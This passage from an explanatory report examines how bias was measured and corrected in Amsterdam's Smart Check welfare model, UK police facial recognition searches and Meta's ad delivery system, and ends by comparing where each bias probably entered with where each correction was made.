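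The standard for a wrongful flag may also have changed. Experts checked the earlier cases without consequences for anyone, while investigators in the pilot handled live applications. The applicants themselves may have changed between 2021 and 2023. Such a change can undo a correction, as it did when a hospital model moved to new wards. Three months of applications may also be too few to rule out chance as the source of part of the 22%.

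The available data cannot separate these explanations. Privacy law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so it ran Lighthouse Reports' tests itself and returned totals. The city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those it had published. Having several caseworkers review the same applications, without knowing the applicants' sex or nationality, could have shown how much the labels depended on who assigned them.

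The Municipality of Amsterdam now lists Smart Check as out of use. The model's register entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes the claim, made before the pilot, that it treats groups more equally than the manual process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### Face searches by the UK police

British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a street camera, with about 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports around 25,000 searches a month in the Police National Database. The software scores how similar each stored face is to the picture and returns the best matches. A trained operator and an investigating officer then check them, and officers are supposed to look for other evidence before acting.

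The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test facial recognition software. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, balanced by sex and ethnicity (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). In 3,513 searches, the database contained the volunteer's photograph, and the laboratory counted how often the software found it. In another 3,914 searches, the photograph was absent, so any match above the similarity threshold was false.

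| Threshold | Correct match found: Asian | Black | White | False match: all | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97.9% | 86.9% | 91.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 99.2% | 96.8% | 96.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

At a threshold of 0.8, searches with a picture of a Black woman produced a false match almost 100 times as often as searches with a picture of a white woman. This ratio is imprecise because the rate for white women is so close to zero. At a threshold of 0.7, the ratio falls to about 5, but the difference between the two rates grows from 10 percentage points to 57.

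A false match can turn someone in the database into a suspect. Most false matches have the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the picture, so the bias falls mainly on the same groups. The National Physical Laboratory also estimated who would be the top false match at a threshold of 0.7 if the people in the pictures had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as those police arrest. Black women make up about 1% of the arrests in its figures but would be 9% of the top false matches, while white men make up 69% of the arrests and would be 29% of the top false matches. The test used a balanced database, unlike the real one, so the true shares will differ.

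Nobody has published an explanation of why the software makes these errors, and the laboratory measured them without looking for a cause. The software's age may be a factor. The police were using version 5.5, which dates from 2020, although its maker had since reached version 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

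The first correction changed the decision rule. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police leaders learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller. This cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the decision the next month.

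The higher threshold applied to everyone, unlike the group-specific thresholds in the benchmark studies. It reduces false matches in every group but does not make the software equally good at recognising people from each group. At a threshold of 0.9, the false matches in the laboratory test disappeared, but the software became 11 percentage points less likely to find Black people than Asian people. A missed match does not harm the suspect, but it may harm a victim or the family of a missing person whom police are trying to identify.

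The drop from 56% to 14% is far larger than the laboratory results would suggest if most leads had been correct. In the laboratory test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lowered the share of correct matches found by only about 7 points. If the laboratory's rates applied to police pictures, almost none of the matches behind the 14% would be false, and only about 15% of searches would have been for somebody in the database. About 41 of the original 56 points would then have been searches that returned only the wrong people.

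However, the laboratory used clear photographs. A blurred picture from a street camera may score low even when compared with a photograph of the right person, so many of the lost leads could have been genuine. The police reversed the decision because of figures on the total number of leads, which don't show how many were correct. They could have followed up a sample of the leads that the higher threshold removed to find out how many were genuine.

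The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in force. The Home Office summary gives the chance of finding a true match at the police setting as over 99%. In the laboratory's results, a rate that high corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or below, which suggests that the police use a setting where false match rates differ widely between groups.

The Home Office's second correction was to buy different software. It has said the new algorithm can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation, and it planned to test the algorithm in operation in early 2026. It later named the algorithm as Idemia's MBSS, intended for a new national face-matching service. Buying a model that makes fewer errors could remove a cause of bias that lies in the old model's features or training, even if nobody identifies that cause. But the evidence for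 the replacement comes from laboratory tests, and experience with the old software suggests that results may differ on police pictures.

In November 2026, the police inspectorate reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. It also found that some officers relied too heavily on matches and that forces did not always record their searches. Forces had made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% had returned at least one possible match. These findings come from CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by a company that sells face comparison software. The 74% rate is hard to reconcile with the threshold that had produced a rate of 14%. Because the figures end in March, they provide little evidence of how well the replacement works.

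Oversight has been slow. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in the week before its statement of 5 December 2025, in which it called this disappointing (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025). In August 2026 the ICO urged police forces to improve how they manage the data involved (Muncaster, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*, 2026). In its response to a public consultation, the government promises a law and an independent body with power to enforce standards (Home Office, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition*, 2026).

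Nobody knows how many people the false matches have harmed. By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but there is no count of people questioned by mistake. The elected commissioners who oversee the forces said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design" (quoted in The Guardian, *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects*, 2025). The inspectors found that officers fail to record searches, so the lack of reported harm is weak evidence that none occurred.

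### Meta's adjustment of advertising bids

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, corrects its ad delivery system while it is running. The system can show an advertisement mainly to one race or sex even if the advertiser wants to reach everyone. In 2022, Meta settled a case with the US Department of Justice over discrimination in housing advertisements and agreed to build the correction, which it calls the Variance Reduction System. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains how the correction works and tests it from outside the company.

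When Meta has space for an advertisement on somebody's screen, it holds an automatic auction. Each competing advertisement gets a total value:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that a person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose a housing advertisement has a bid of 2 and a quality score of 0.01. If the model predicts a 3% chance of a click for one person and 2% for another, the total values are 0.07 and 0.05, so the advertisement is less likely to win the auction for the second person. If predicted click rates differ between men and women, the advertisement will reach them at different rates.

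The correction works in a loop after the advertisement starts running.

1. Meta calculates the eligible ratio for each group. This is the group's share of all advertisements of any kind shown in the past 30 days to people who fit the advertiser's criteria.
2. It calculates the delivery ratio, which is the group's share of the times this particular advertisement has appeared.
3. It adds up the absolute differences between the two ratios across groups and halves the sum. Meta calls the result the variance, although it is not the variance of statistics textbooks. If women should make up 50% of the views but make up 60%, the variance is 10%.
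4. A machine learning model decides whether to raise or lower the bid for the next viewer, and the loop repeats.

In the example, multiplying the bid by 1.5 for the second person would raise the total value to 0.07, the same as the first person's. The model that makes this decision receives a numerical summary of the person and the latest variance, but not the person's race or sex. It learns which change is likely to help. Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and zip codes.

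The settlement sets targets for the share of housing advertisements whose variance must stay below 10% or 5%.

| Requirement | Advertisements shown at least 300 times | At least 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex at most 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Variance by sex at most 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Variance by estimated race at most 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Variance by estimated race at most 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

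Imana and colleagues found ways to meet these targets without giving more people a fair chance to see an advertisement. Variance is calculated from views rather than viewers, so it can be zero when 100 men see an advertisement once each and one woman sees it 100 times. The targets also give small and large campaigns equal weight. In a sample of 32,867 political advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views. If housing advertisements follow the same pattern, Meta could leave the largest campaigns uncorrected and still meet the 81% target for race. The researchers did not find that Meta does this.

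To measure the system's effect, the researchers ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements for products such as hair care, golf, university courses and insurance. They labelled one advertisement in each pair as a housing advertisement, which switches the correction on. Each advertisement ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and was shown to groups of North Carolina voters with equal numbers of Black and white people and equal numbers of men and women.

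Variance by race fell from above 10% without the correction to below 10% with it in all 18 comparisons, and to below 5% in 15 of them. Variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of 18 comparisons, so there was less to correct. But the corrected advertisements reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost per thousand people reached rose by 12.02%. With a fixed budget, the second figure largely follows from the first. Meta had passed the cost of the correction on to advertisers, and some people no longer saw the advertisements as a result.

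Some gaps between groups shrank because fewer people in every group saw the advertisement. The advertisement for the hair product was the clearest test, because without the correction it went mainly to Black people and women. In four of six comparisons, the correction reduced the number of people who saw it in both groups, including the group that had already seen it less.

The audit had to estimate Meta's baseline because the company does not publish it. Imana and colleagues used the average audience of the corrected advertisements, assuming that the system works as intended. This is partly circular, since corrected advertisements tend to be close to their own average. The change in the racial makeup of audiences is probably still real, because the audiences of different advertisements became similar once the correction was on. The findings on reach and cost do not depend on the baseline.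 To stop the two advertisements in each pair from competing with each other, the audit sent them to different sets of people, so some of the differences may reflect competition from other advertisers.

The settlement's reviewer could not have found the higher cost because it gets no data on prices and runs no advertisements itself. Meta pays the reviewer, which checks the arithmetic on totals that Meta prepares.

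Meta also applies the system voluntarily to employment and credit advertisements, for which the settlement sets no targets. When the researchers labelled the hair product advertisement as one of these, its variance stayed above 10%, about the same as without correction. They ran this test on only one advertisement, but the contrast with housing suggests that the legal targets matter more than the software.

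Imana and colleagues tested a much simpler correction, splitting each $20 budget equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women and running a separate campaign for each. In most of the 36 comparisons, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money. The result resembles the one for image classifiers, where a model that used the protected attribute openly was easier to control than networks that had learned to infer it. However, equal budgets do not guarantee equal audiences, and an advertiser would need Meta's help to divide people by race.

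Meta's correction changes the bid but not the estimated action rate, so the predictions that favour one group and cause the skew remain. The paired advertisements show this, since the uncorrected one in every pair still had an audience skewed by race, although the researchers had picked some advertisements because they expected a skew. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the skew comes from errors in the predictions and how much from real differences in what people click on.

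When the Department of Justice announced the system in January 2023, court oversight of the settlement was due to last until June 2026. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system running since then.

### Where each correction was applied

None of the four organisations appears to have used a formal causal graph. Obermeyer and colleagues came closest to causal reasoning, because they asked how race could affect cost among equally sick people and then changed the label in response. The table compares the step where each bias probably entered with the step that the organisation or researchers changed.

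| System | Where the bias probably entered | Where the correction was made | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-care algorithm | Labels, because of unequal access to care in society | Labels, followed by retraining | Stored records |
| Smart Check | Labels and sampling | Weights of training records, followed by retraining | New applicants |
| Police face search | Features or training, cause not established | Decision rule, then a new model | Police searches for the threshold, laboratory photographs for the new model |
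| Meta's advertisements | Training on past behaviour, and perhaps society | Decision rule, through bids | Live advertisements |

The health-care correction is the only one aimed at a step already shown to be at fault. It also produced the most impressive result, though on the easiest test. Smart Check also looked successful when the city had tested it only on stored applications, and nobody has published a comparable trial of the new health-care label on incoming patients.

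Corrections to the decision rule were quick to make and easy to undo. The police chiefs abandoned their correction within a month, after it reduced the number of leads they got, and Meta's correction has no effect on advertisements outside the categories it covers. Neither correction changed the underlying model. A new label or new weights last until somebody retrains the model, but they take longer to introduce and, as happened in Amsterdam, their side effects may appear only when they affect real people.

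A causal graph might have helped Amsterdam most. It would have included an arrow from a caseworker's suspicion to an applicant's presence in the training data, and another from the caseworker's judgment to the label. Those arrows would have given the city a reason to check the labels before changing the weights. Caseworkers would still have needed to review old files, because the city could not have learned from a graph which of their suspicions had been fair.
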